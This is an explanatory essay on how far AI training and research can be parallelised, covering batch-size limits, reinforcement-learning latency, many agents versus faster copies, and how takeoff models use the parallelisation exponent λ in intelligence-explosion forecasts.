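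Data parallelism suits this arrangement because the copies of the model exchange gradients only once per step. Suppose two sites each have a copy of the trillion-parameter model on 8,192 chips, and each parameter's gradient is two bytes. With only two copies, each site receives one number per parameter, or about 2 trillion bytes per step. If a step takes 20 seconds, as in Meta's test, each site receives 100 gigabytes a second, or about 12 megabytes a second per chip. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometres of fibre, which adds little to a 20-second step.

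Tensor parallelism would be far too slow over the same distance. For Llama 405B, *MCCL* reports more than half a million tensor-parallel exchanges of one kind for every 16 data-parallel exchanges. If the chips had to wait 5 milliseconds for each tensor-parallel exchange, the delays would total about 44 minutes.

Meta's test with 98,000 chips followed this principle across four buildings. The delay between chips in different buildings was 30 times as long as between chips in the same rack, so each copy of the model stayed within one building and only the gradients travelled between buildings. Prometheus also spreads hundreds of thousands of chips over several buildings. Both sets of buildings are close together, so the results are weaker evidence that training can work across distant regions.

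When connections between sites are slow, developers can also let each site take many training steps before the sites combine their results. This reduces communication, but the sites' copies of the model diverge and the model may learn less from the same data.

### Why the steps have to wait for each other

A training run has two serial dependencies. Within each step, the layers must be computed in order during the forward pass and in reverse order during the backward pass. Pipeline parallelism keeps chips busy while they would otherwise wait for other layers, but it doesn't shorten the path through the layers. Each step also depends on the updated parameters from the previous step. This second dependency is easier to reduce, because a developer can use larger batches and so take fewer steps.

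Larger batches help because a gradient from a small sample of text is a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to adjust the model. Averaging over more text reduces the noise, so the computer can make a larger adjustment in each step. But once the estimate is accurate enough, averaging over more text hardly changes the direction. The critical batch size is roughly the point where this happens.

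Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use a standard model of the trade-off. Let B be the batch size and B_crit the critical batch size. To reach a given quality of model, a developer needs

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

data = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

S_min is the fewest steps needed to reach this quality with enormous batches, and D_min is the least data needed to reach it with tiny batches. The first formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, with S_min as the part that more processors can't shorten.

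| Batch size, compared with B_crit | Steps, compared with S_min | Data, compared with D_min |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

If the developer adds chips in proportion to the batch size, each step takes as long as before. Going from a tenth of the critical batch size to the critical size then takes ten times as many chips and makes the run 5.5 times faster. Another tenfold increase makes it only 1.8 times faster. Even doubling the batch from the critical size cuts the number of steps by only 25%, while using 50% more data and so about 50% more arithmetic.

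### How fast does the critical batch size grow?

The critical batch size appears to grow more slowly than the amount of training data, so larger runs need more steps. Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and found that the critical batch size depends on the amount of training data, not on the size of the model. They also cite a fit by Zhang and colleagues in which it grows as the 0.47th power of the data. Under that fit, ten times the data allows about three times the batch size, so the run needs about 3.4 times as many steps.

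To finish in the same time, a larger training run has to complete each step faster. By a common rule of thumb, the best use of 100 times the arithmetic is a model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the data. The batch grows only about threefold, so the run needs more than three times as many steps, and each step takes about 30 times as much work. A developer with 100 times the chips who wants to finish in the same three months therefore has to complete each step in less than a third of the time. Today's steps take seconds, so there is still room for this.

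Bergsma and colleagues suggest saving time by training a smaller model on more data. The smaller model makes each step quicker, and the extra data allows a larger batch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that this also means more steps, which would be a disadvantage if delays in the network or inside the chips limited the speed of training. These delays aren't the limit at present, so a developer in a hurry could well choose the smaller model.

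#### Starting with small batches

The critical batch size also changes during a run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) resumed training two language models from copies saved at different points, trying several batch sizes from each to find the largest that did no harm. That size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens.

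They therefore trained a model with 1 billion parameters on small batches first and doubled the batch size twice during training. This took 43% fewer steps and produced a slightly better model. With enough chips to process the larger batches without lengthening each step, the run would be about 1.75 times as fast. The gain comes from a better method, which is available to any developer that hadn't already been increasing its batch size, but it can't be repeated indefinitely.

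The levelling off may be a problem for very long runs, because if the critical batch size stops growing, training on more data takes proportionally more steps. Merrill and colleagues aren't sure whether their result is consistent with the steady growth others have found by comparing whole runs.

#### Doubts about the formula

Another problem with the standard formula is that it implies a batch of one would use data most efficiently, whereas with current training methods very small batches do worse. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, instead models the effects of batch size and number of steps separately. In this model, the best batch size grows as about the 0.57th power of the amount of data. Earlier estimates of the exponent range from 0.38 to 0.69, so a tenfold increase in data could allow a batch 2.4 to 4.9 times as large.

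Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that the standard formula fails under a schedule many developers now use, which keeps the size of each adjustment to the model constant for most of the run and reduces it only at the end. Smaller batches needed less data to reach modest quality, but larger batches needed less to reach high quality. Large batches may therefore need less extra data than the standard formula predicts. They fitted their new formula to models with at most 1 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to the largest runs.

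A shortage of text could have the opposite effect. Developers who run out of new text have to train on the same text several times, and Min (2026) found in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* that smaller batches then work better. The noise in their gradients seems to stop the model from memorising the text. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did best with batches of about 260,000 tokens, a third or less of the size given by two formulas for fresh data.

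Min extrapolates that a 70-billion-parameter model trained with small batches could take more than 20 years to learn nearly everything it can from 10 trillion tokens of text. No developer would wait that long, and Min shows that larger batches are better when time is short. But in some of the experiments, a small batch on fewer chips produced a better model by the same deadline than a large batch on more chips. Min also tried letting groups of chips work separately and combine their results occasionally, but this didn't reliably give large batches the benefits of small ones.

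### A forecast of the limits

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated the largest possible training runs under these constraints. They forecast that, with 2024 chips and methods, utilisation would start to fall once a three-month run exceeded about 10^28 operations. A run of more than about 10^31 operations could not finish in three months, however many chips the developer had.

The second limit can be worked out by hand, assuming a model with 100 layers and a delay of at least 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication and its associated communication. Each layer needs two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a training step has 400 in sequence and takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months allows about 2.2 billion such steps. With 4 million tokens per step, the model could train on about 9 × 10^15 tokens. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough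 for about 430 trillion parameters, and training a model of that size takes about 2 × 10^31 operations.

Both limits are rough. In the simplified calculation, they grow as the square of the batch size and shrink as the square of the number of layers, so a batch five times as large would raise them 25-fold. Such a batch is plausible, because Schaipp's formula gives a best batch of about 19 million tokens for 15 trillion tokens of data. With a more optimistic rule for how batches grow, the simulation moves the point where utilisation falls from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33. However, utilisation could fall sooner than simulated, because the simulation leaves out failures, which already took up about a seventh of Meta's time.

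#### How close are today's runs?

When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote their paper, the largest training run was about a hundredth of the size at which they expected trouble. At the growth rate of the time, developers would reach that size in about three years.

The forecast seems to be roughly on schedule so far. At the speed of Meta's test, and with 80% of the time spent on training, 98,000 H100s could do about 2.7 × 10^26 operations in three months. If a company now used 300,000 GB200s at 30% utilisation and lost 15% of the time to failures, it could do about 1.5 × 10^27 operations in the same period. A million of these chips could do about 5 × 10^27, half of the lower limit.

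But the limit has probably risen too. The simulation assumed that only eight chips at a time had the fastest connections, while current racks link 72. If all the H100s in a cluster had such connections, utilisation would stay high until training runs reached about 4 × 10^29 operations, 20 times the limit in the main forecast. Racks of 72 should provide part of this gain. But a GB200 does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so it needs faster connections just to match the H100's utilisation.

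Money could run out before training runs reach the higher limit. At September 2024 prices, renting H100s for a run of 10^30 operations would have cost more than a trillion dollars, and that run would be only about a twentieth of the size that delays rule out.

### Long attempts in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also has a serial dependency. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. As with copies of an AI, extra chips can easily run more attempts at once but can't make a single attempt much shorter.

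Suppose an attempt takes 100,000 tokens and the model writes 100 tokens a second, so each attempt lasts about 17 minutes. If the model needs 1,000 updates, and each has to wait for a new set of attempts, this stage takes a minimum of about 12 days. If the task is research, the AI may also have to wait for its own experiments. With attempts that last ten hours, 1,000 updates would take more than a year.

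Developers reduce the waiting by training asynchronously, so the model keeps learning from finished attempts while others are in progress. Some of these attempts come from slightly older versions of the model, so they are less informative about how the current one behaves. The chips that do the training can still run out of work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the speed of asynchronous training depends partly on the supply of completed attempts.

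More chips can increase the supply of training attempts, but only by running more of them in parallel. If the model has to try something, learn from it and then try something harder, the number of rounds matters more than the number of attempts in each. A developer could shorten the rounds by using faster chips or by teaching the skill through shorter tasks.

### Larger runs or shorter runs?

Fodor's objection is weakest for larger training runs and stronger for shorter ones. Software for training on 100,000 chips already exists. Meta had to redesign its own software at that scale, but it kept most of the benefit of the extra chips.

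In the formula behind Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limits, the largest efficient run grows as the square of the time available if the batch size and the number of layers stay the same. The shortest efficient time for a given run therefore grows only as the square root of its size, so a project can shorten a run by much less than it could enlarge it.

The trillion-parameter model from the earlier example takes 9 × 10^25 operations to train. About 29,000 H100s could do this in three months at 40% utilisation. According to the 2024 forecast, a project could train a model that needs about 220 times as many operations in the same three months before utilisation suffered. But it could make the original run only about 15 times faster, finishing in six days on about 430,000 chips. Beyond that, each extra chip would save less and less time. Because of delays within and between chips, no number of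 them could finish the 3.75 million steps in less than about four hours.

Six days would be fast enough for a very rapid takeoff, but a project with 430,000 chips would probably want a larger model. For a run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations, the same forecast gives a shortest efficient time of about 25 days. Better connections or larger batches would shorten the run, while failures and reinforcement learning would lengthen it. If each new generation of AI takes more operations to train than the last, the minimum length of a training run will rise unless developers find ways to take fewer or faster steps.

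## Can many copies of an AI replace one that thinks faster?

Many copies of an AI can replace one that thinks faster if the work divides into separate parts, or if every copy can attempt the whole problem and someone can tell which attempt succeeded. They can't if each step needs the result of the previous one. Extra copies need no parallel software, so their value depends on how much they achieve together.

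### Many attempts at the same problem

Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and that it is easy to check the answer. If N copies try independently, then

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.99^N

This comes to 63% for 100 copies, 87% for 200 and 98% for 400. A project with only one problem therefore soon gains little from more copies. But a project with many problems can assign the extra copies to the others, and doubling the copies then solves about twice as many problems.

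Copies also save time. One copy needs 100 attempts on average to find an answer, while 100 copies working in parallel need an average of 1.6 rounds of attempts, so they find it about 63 times sooner. But they still need at least one full round, which takes a week if each attempt takes a week. A copy that thinks ten times faster would finish each attempt in about 17 hours.

The formula assumes that the copies fail independently. Copies of one model had the same training, so they probably fail on many of the same problems. Suppose the model has a 2% chance on half of all problems and no chance on the other half, which still averages 1%. A hundred copies then solve 43% of the problems instead of 63%, and no number of copies can solve more than half. A project can reduce this effect by using different models or by telling the copies to try different approaches.

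If nobody can check the answers, the project has to choose between them another way, such as by a vote. Suppose 101 copies vote on a yes-or-no question. If each copy independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. Voting is also little use on the problem that each copy has a 1% chance of solving, because there would be about 99 wrong answers for each correct one.

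A computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, and good tests can catch most errors in a program. Ideas for training better AI are harder to check, because someone has to try them out. If 400 copies each propose an idea, and each test takes 1,000 chips for a day, the tests use 400,000 chip-days. The copies may then spend most of their time waiting for chips.

### When are parallel attempts worth the cost?

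Economists have studied the same choice in human research. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, modelled how many competing projects the US Air Force should run at once. Parallel projects made most sense when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which approach was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. They were therefore better suited to the early stages of development, which cost less.

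In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2007) found that it pays to support more approaches when success is worth more and when each approach is less likely to succeed. For example, suppose an attempt costs $1,000 and success is worth $1 million. Another attempt is then worth paying for if it adds at least 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success. This justifies about 44 attempts if each has a 10% chance of success, but about 230 if each has a 1% chance. If success is worth ten times as much, $10 million, the number of 1% attempts worth making only doubles, to about 460.

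The project could also make 115 attempts first and the other 115 only if those fail. This gives the same chance of success for about a third less money on average, but it may take twice as long. Scherer found that combining parallel and sequential attempts in this way was more profitable than purely parallel work, though more than two rounds added little. In a race between AI companies, a project might prefer to make all the attempts at once.

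Nelson's conditions favour many attempts when an AI is working on a proof or a small program, because another attempt takes only some computing time. They don't favour 200 full-sized training runs, each of which would occupy a company's largest cluster for months.

### Longer reasoning or more attempts?

A project can also use extra computation to let one copy think for longer. Experiments comparing this with making more attempts, for the same total number of tokens, have given conflicting results.

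Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, tested five open models on three sets of hard reasoning problems. They compared a vote among independent answers with fewer, longer chains in which the model built on its earlier attempts. The longer chains were more accurate in 95.6% of configurations, by up to 46.7%.

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports the opposite for three reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, running lines of reasoning in parallel gave about 22% higher accuracy than repeatedly telling the model to wait and think more. Forcing a model to continue sometimes made its answers worse. The two studies lengthened the reasoning in different ways, which may explain the conflict. Extra steps help more when the model has an earlier attempt to improve than when it has already finished and only reconsiders a correct answer.

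Reasoning has a clearer advantage on long tasks. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers gave long tasks to Google's Gemma 3. At each turn, the model either reasoned before answering or used about the same number of tokens to give several immediate answers and take a vote. Voting helped slightly, but reasoning helped much more.

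*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for this. A transformer's layers allow only a fixed number of sequential steps per token, so the model gets more steps by writing out its reasoning. Taking a vote among a thousand copies that answer immediately adds almost no sequential steps.

Liu and colleagues use sudoku to illustrate which problems parallel computing can speed up. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many squares independently, while in a hard one each square depends on the others. A hundred easy puzzles may need as much work in total as one hard puzzle, but a hundred solvers would speed up only the easy ones. They argue that mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making are like the hard puzzle. Their argument depends on the unproved conjecture that P and NC are different, and they concede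 that typical cases and approximate answers may be easier to parallelise.

Projects can use more than one method. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs along with proofs of their correctness, so a computer can check every attempt. The best balance between the number of turns per attempt and the number of attempts depended on the total budget, and perhaps on how the developer had trained the model.

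### Teams of agents

Copies can also divide up a task and send each other messages. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with teams of up to four, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tried four ways of organising a team, including one with a coordinator and one whose members worked separately. A whole team had the same maximum number of working rounds as a single agent, so each member had fewer.

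| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with the best type of team | Change with the worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

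The changes are relative, so the best type of team raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. That work divides easily because one agent can look through regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third considers the effects on operations.

Crafting an object in Minecraft is a short sequence of steps. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. A team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The extra messages between agents used up effort they needed for the task.

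Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Better models will pass this threshold on more tasks, though their developers will presumably give them harder ones.

These results leave open whether extra chips can help with sequential tasks. The teams had to share a fixed number of rounds, whereas a project that buys more chips can add agents without giving the first agent fewer rounds. The agents that worked separately also had no way to identify the best answer, because the system just joined their outputs. Their poor results aren't evidence against making many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer. Teams of thousands may also behave very differently from teams of four.

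#### Does talking to each other help?

Researchers often compare a team with a single answer from one model, which gives the team an advantage because it makes more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra attempts. A team had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these its advantage disappeared when it was compared with several independent answers combined.

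One of the nine studies covered 14 combinations of models and tests. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a vote among five answers 74.7%, and a debate among five agents 71.5%. The five answers in the vote were the ones the agents gave before debating. The debate therefore used more computation than the vote but improved accuracy less.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows how discussion can make a group less accurate. Suppose that in each round, an agent with a wrong answer has a 30% chance of changing to the right one, and an agent with the right answer has a 10% chance of changing to a wrong one. The share of agents who are right then moves towards 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. A group that starts at 60% improves to 66% after one round, but a group that starts at 80% falls to 78%.

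Discussion also takes a lot of computation, because every agent has to read what the others have written. If questions and answers are equally long, a two-round debate among five agents takes as much computation as 20 separate answers, and a debate among a hundred takes as much as 5,150. Agents with the same information can't learn new facts from each other, so they have more to gain from discussion if each has seen different evidence, as in the financial analysis.

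Dividing the work doesn't always save time either. *SquidAgent* (2026) identifies two kinds of extra work that a single agent avoids: each worker has to learn the same background separately, and someone has to fix conflicts between the finished parts. Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours. Four agents could each do a quarter of it in two and a half hours. But if each also needs an hour to learn the background, and the conflicts take two hours to fix, the job takes five and a half hours. If the conflicts take seven hours to fix, the team is slower than the single agent.

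The evidence for teams is better on long tasks. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a team that split computer tasks into smaller ones did better than both a single agent and eight separate attempts of which only one had to succeed. Its lead grew as the agents took more actions. But the benefit depends on the model as well as the task. In *WybeCoder*, dividing a program into subgoals worked better than using a single agent when the model was Gemini 3, but worse when it was Claude 4.5 or GPT-5.

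### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, a much larger group of agents solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time.

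The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it finished 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents on its list of problems. If all 10,000 had worked throughout, that would be about 100 agent-years, but the true figure is lower because OpenAI moved many of them over from other problems partway through.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. At Aschenbrenner's assumed human rate of 100 tokens a minute, a person would need about 2,500 years to think that much. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, or about $6.5 million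 for the tokens used on Navier–Stokes. The internal model may have cost more or less than that to run.

OpenAI used several of the methods that make parallel work effective. It asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a counterexample. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later shared the most useful ideas from each group with the others. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

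But not all of the work happened in parallel. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. After they solved it, OpenAI gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. That step had to wait for the Euler result, however many agents were available.

The run shows that 10,000 agents can work usefully on one hard problem despite the overhead of coordinating them. It doesn't show how much the last 9,000 contributed, because OpenAI did not report a run with fewer agents on the same problem. A thousand agents might have needed only a little longer, or might never have found the proof. The Euler result isn't a fair comparison because it was a different problem, which the company had expected to be easier.

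OpenAI also switched to a better-trained version of its model during the run, and its staff decided which problems and ideas to pursue. The staff had heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which gave them a reason to think success was possible. To measure the return on extra agents, researchers would need to run groups of different sizes several times with the same model and the same starting information.

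### The case for speed

A copy that thinks 100 times faster can do almost anything that 100 ordinary copies can do, by working on each part in turn. But the 100 copies can't always match the fast one. If a project has 100 steps that must be done in order, and each takes an ordinary copy a week, the fast copy finishes in a week, while the 100 copies take nearly two years. For the same total output, the fast copy is therefore usually better, unless the work involves a lot of waiting for experiments or other people.

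The fast copy has more of what Yudkowsky calls "serial causal depth", meaning room for events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Intel didn't try to produce new chips twice as fast by hiring twice as many researchers, which suggests it expected many discoveries to depend on earlier ones. Yudkowsky also thinks human science has benefited much more from extra decades than from extra scientists.

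Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that a mind that thinks 10% faster gains more than a month of extra thinking time each year. More parallel computing power might not make a mind faster, but Sotala suggests it could act like a larger working memory and let the mind consider more things at once.

Human science may be poor evidence about AI copies, though. Yudkowsky suspects that human science scales badly mainly because of human institutions and the slowness of speech, rather than because discoveries have to come in order. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against more than 50,000 people on the internet, who voted on each move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov still won. AIs might be able to copy skills or half-finished analysis from one mind to another,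 which the team's members could not do. But Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's discussions, which makes the game weaker evidence.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *From AGI to ASI* that running more copies of a model doesn't make any one of them more intelligent, but that the copies could staff large organisations that achieve much more than any individual. Copies can start with the same memories, so a company doesn't have to spend 20 years educating each one. They can also share what they learn afterwards, even by averaging the changes to their parameters.

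Speed also helps less when thinking isn't the main limit. Yudkowsky writes that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. Speed would help more in mathematics, which depends almost entirely on thought. AI research is somewhere in between, because a faster researcher still has to wait for the chips to finish an experiment but can analyse the results sooner. Yudkowsky doesn't expect faster hardware to be a major continuing cause of an intelligence explosion, but he thinks better algorithms could speed up an AI by reducing the number of steps each thought takes.

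### How fast can one copy run?

If the 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents wrote all 130 billion tokens and worked for the full 88 hours, each averaged about 41 tokens a second, including any time spent waiting for tools. That is about 25 times the assumed human rate. The estimate is rough, because agents joined partway through and other groups may have written some of the tokens. But it suggests that a company can already run many copies that are also much faster than people.

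Each copy is hard to speed up further because the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory for every token. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, each stored in one byte, and runs on eight chips that can each read 3 trillion bytes a second. Reading the parameters takes 4.2 milliseconds. Unavoidable delays add one millisecond, as in the earlier example with 100 layers, so each copy can write at most about 190 tokens a second.

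With 64 chips, the reading takes only 0.5 milliseconds but the delays stay the same, so the limit rises to about 660 tokens a second. The project has bought eight times as many chips to make each copy 3.4 times faster. It could instead have set up seven more groups of eight chips and run eight times as many copies at the old speed. In this example, each token from the faster system costs about 2.4 times as much, and adding more chips can't take a copy beyond 1,000 tokens a second.

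A chip can read a model's parameters once and use them for many copies, which is why companies usually serve many users at once. If a chip runs too many copies, its arithmetic speed or the memory each copy needs for its own text becomes the limit, and every copy slows down. Running fewer copies on each chip speeds them up again, but each token then costs more.

Better methods and different chips can raise the limit. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If each pass produces three tokens on average, generation is nearly three times as fast, not counting the small model's time. The gain is smaller when the text is hard to predict, as original research may be. Liu and colleagues recommend more investment in chips built for sequential speed, such as Cerebras's wafer-scale chips, whose on-chip memory can be read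 very quickly.

Speed can't entirely replace having many copies either. At 1,000 tokens a second, one copy would take about four years to write the 130 billion tokens that the agents wrote in less than four days. It might need fewer tokens, because separate agents repeat each other's work and a single copy could learn from each failure before trying again. But if all the agents had been ten times faster, and nothing else had delayed them, they would have finished in about nine hours. Nobody knows whether 100,000 agents at the original speed could have finished that quickly.

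A project can also mix the two, running its fastest, most expensive copies on the steps that hold up all the other work and slower, cheaper copies on the rest.

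## How do takeoff models count parallel research, and how much does it change their forecasts?

Most takeoff models raise research effort to a power, the parallelisation exponent λ (lambda). λ is usually below 1, so doubling the researchers less than doubles the pace of progress. A low λ can make an intelligence explosion much slower, but it doesn't necessarily prevent one. Whether an explosion happens depends more on how quickly improvements get harder to find and on how much researchers can achieve without extra chips for experiments.

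### The standard equation

Economists developed the usual equation to describe technological progress in general. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI. If R stands for research effort, it is

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × R^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and θ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of improvement:

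growth rate of A = θ × A^(φ − 1) × R^λ

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is below 1, improvements get harder to find, so the growth rate falls unless research effort rises. For example, if φ is 0.5, the same researchers improve algorithms at half the percentage rate once the algorithms are four times as good.

The exponent λ describes how much research speeds up when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, then 1,000 times as many researchers make progress 1,000 times as fast. If λ is 0.7, they make it 126 times as fast, and if λ is 0.4, only 16 times. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes", because researchers duplicate each other's work. λ also has to account for time spent coordinating and for discoveries that depend on earlier ones.

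### When does AI research become explosive?

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, R depends on A. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so research effort doubles too. Putting R in proportion to A gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(φ + λ − 1)

If φ + λ is above 1, progress speeds up as the algorithms improve, producing a software-only intelligence explosion. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, growth slows down.

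Forethought illustrates the threshold with imaginary AIs that write research papers. One AI starts out writing one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. But if every doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

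This example assumes that two AIs write twice as many papers as one. In the table, each doubling still requires 1.5 times as many papers, and only λ changes.

| λ | Papers from twice as many AIs | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time to become about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 0.75 | 7.5 months |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 0.92 | 14 months |
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 1.14 | 38 months |

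With λ at 0.7 there is still an explosion, but efficiency becomes infinite after 26 months instead of eight. There is no explosion with λ at 0.4, though a thousandfold gain in just over three years would still be very fast.

#### What past progress says about λ

The table treats λ and φ as separate facts, but forecasters can't observe either of them directly. They mostly see how fast algorithms have improved and how fast research effort has grown. If both have grown at steady rates, the equation implies that

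growth rate of A / growth rate of R = λ / (1 − φ)

This ratio, often called the returns to research, is the number of times the algorithms double for each doubling of research effort. When φ is below 1, the ratio is above 1 exactly when φ + λ is above 1. The historical record can therefore be evidence about whether an explosion would happen without showing what λ is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes this point about a more detailed model, in which the data also determine only combinations of the exponents.

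Suppose algorithmic efficiency has doubled 1.2 times for each doubling of research effort. If λ is 0.6, φ must be 0.5. If λ is 0.3, φ must be 0.75, because researchers who gained less from working in parallel must have found improvements easier to make. Both cases lead to an explosion, but each doubling is about 7% shorter than the last if λ is 0.6, and only about 3% shorter if λ is 0.3. Efficiency therefore becomes infinite after about 15 times the length of the first doubling if λ is 0.6, and about 29 times if λ is 0.3.

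Someone who expects a fizzle because research is hard to parallelise therefore also needs to show that the returns to research are below 1, or that AI research will be harder to parallelise than the human research in the data.

### Where do the values of λ come from?

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model uses a default value of 0.7. Trent Kannegieter's *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* traces this to a 2020 paper on machine learning by Tamay Besiroglu. Besiroglu's estimates are far lower, at 0.02 to 0.13, and he contrasts them with a figure of about 0.2 from a statistical review of research in many fields.

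A thousandfold increase in researchers makes progress 126 times as fast if λ is 0.7, four times as fast if λ is 0.2, and only 15% faster if λ is 0.02.

Estimating λ is hard because the number of researchers in a field usually grows while the easy discoveries run out. If the number of researchers doubles and the field's total rate of discovery stays the same, they may be getting in each other's way, or the remaining problems may be harder. To separate the two effects, an economist would need something like a sudden increase in researchers that had nothing to do with the state of the field.

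Kannegieter also gives general reasons to expect a low λ in AI. Competing companies work on the same ideas in secret, the United States and China duplicate each other's work, and investors who don't understand the technology fund hopeless projects. A commenter on the review replies that many other industries have the same problems, and Kannegieter partly agrees.

These facts about how people organise research would apply much less to a million copies of an AI inside one company, which can share code and results without worrying about competitors. Another commenter suggests that such copies would be more like "one giant researcher" than a crowd. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so they may duplicate each other's work more than people do. Evidence from human research doesn't settle which effect is larger.

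#### More researchers or faster researchers?

Models can also go wrong by treating all research effort as if it came from extra people. A third objection in the comments on Kannegieter's review is that if AI writes the code and each researcher finishes a project in half the time, researchers are not doing any more work in parallel, so there is no reason to apply λ.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) separates the two effects when it estimates the first boost from automation. It imagines that an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs that each think 30 times as fast. The calculation assumes that a tenfold increase in thinking speed makes software progress only about three times as fast (10 to the power 0.5), because experiments also need chips. Extra copies get a further penalty, with λ set at 0.6:

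- The extra copies make progress 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8 times, as fast.
- The extra speed makes it 30^0.5, or 5.5 times, as fast.

Together they give a factor of 15. With 900 times as many AIs at human speed, the same formula would give a factor of only 7.7, and with the original number of researchers thinking 900 times as fast, it would give 30. The total amount of thinking is the same in all three cases, so a model that counts only total labour would not capture this fourfold difference.

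*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) takes the more extreme position that extra AIs can do routine work in parallel, such as tuning a model's settings, but add nothing to the search for new designs, because insight comes one step at a time. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could still get through a year's worth of such steps in under four days. On this view, only faster thinking could make takeoff fast.

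This amounts to setting λ to zero for new ideas, which is hard to believe because researchers who don't know which approach will work can still try several at once.

### How much does λ change the forecasts?

Kannegieter tested Davidson's 2023 model by lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1. On the model's best-guess settings, this moved the date at which AI could do all the tasks in the economy from 2040 to 2045. A commenter found a delay of two years on the model's aggressive settings, which put that date at 2027, and a delay of three years on the commenter's own preferred settings.

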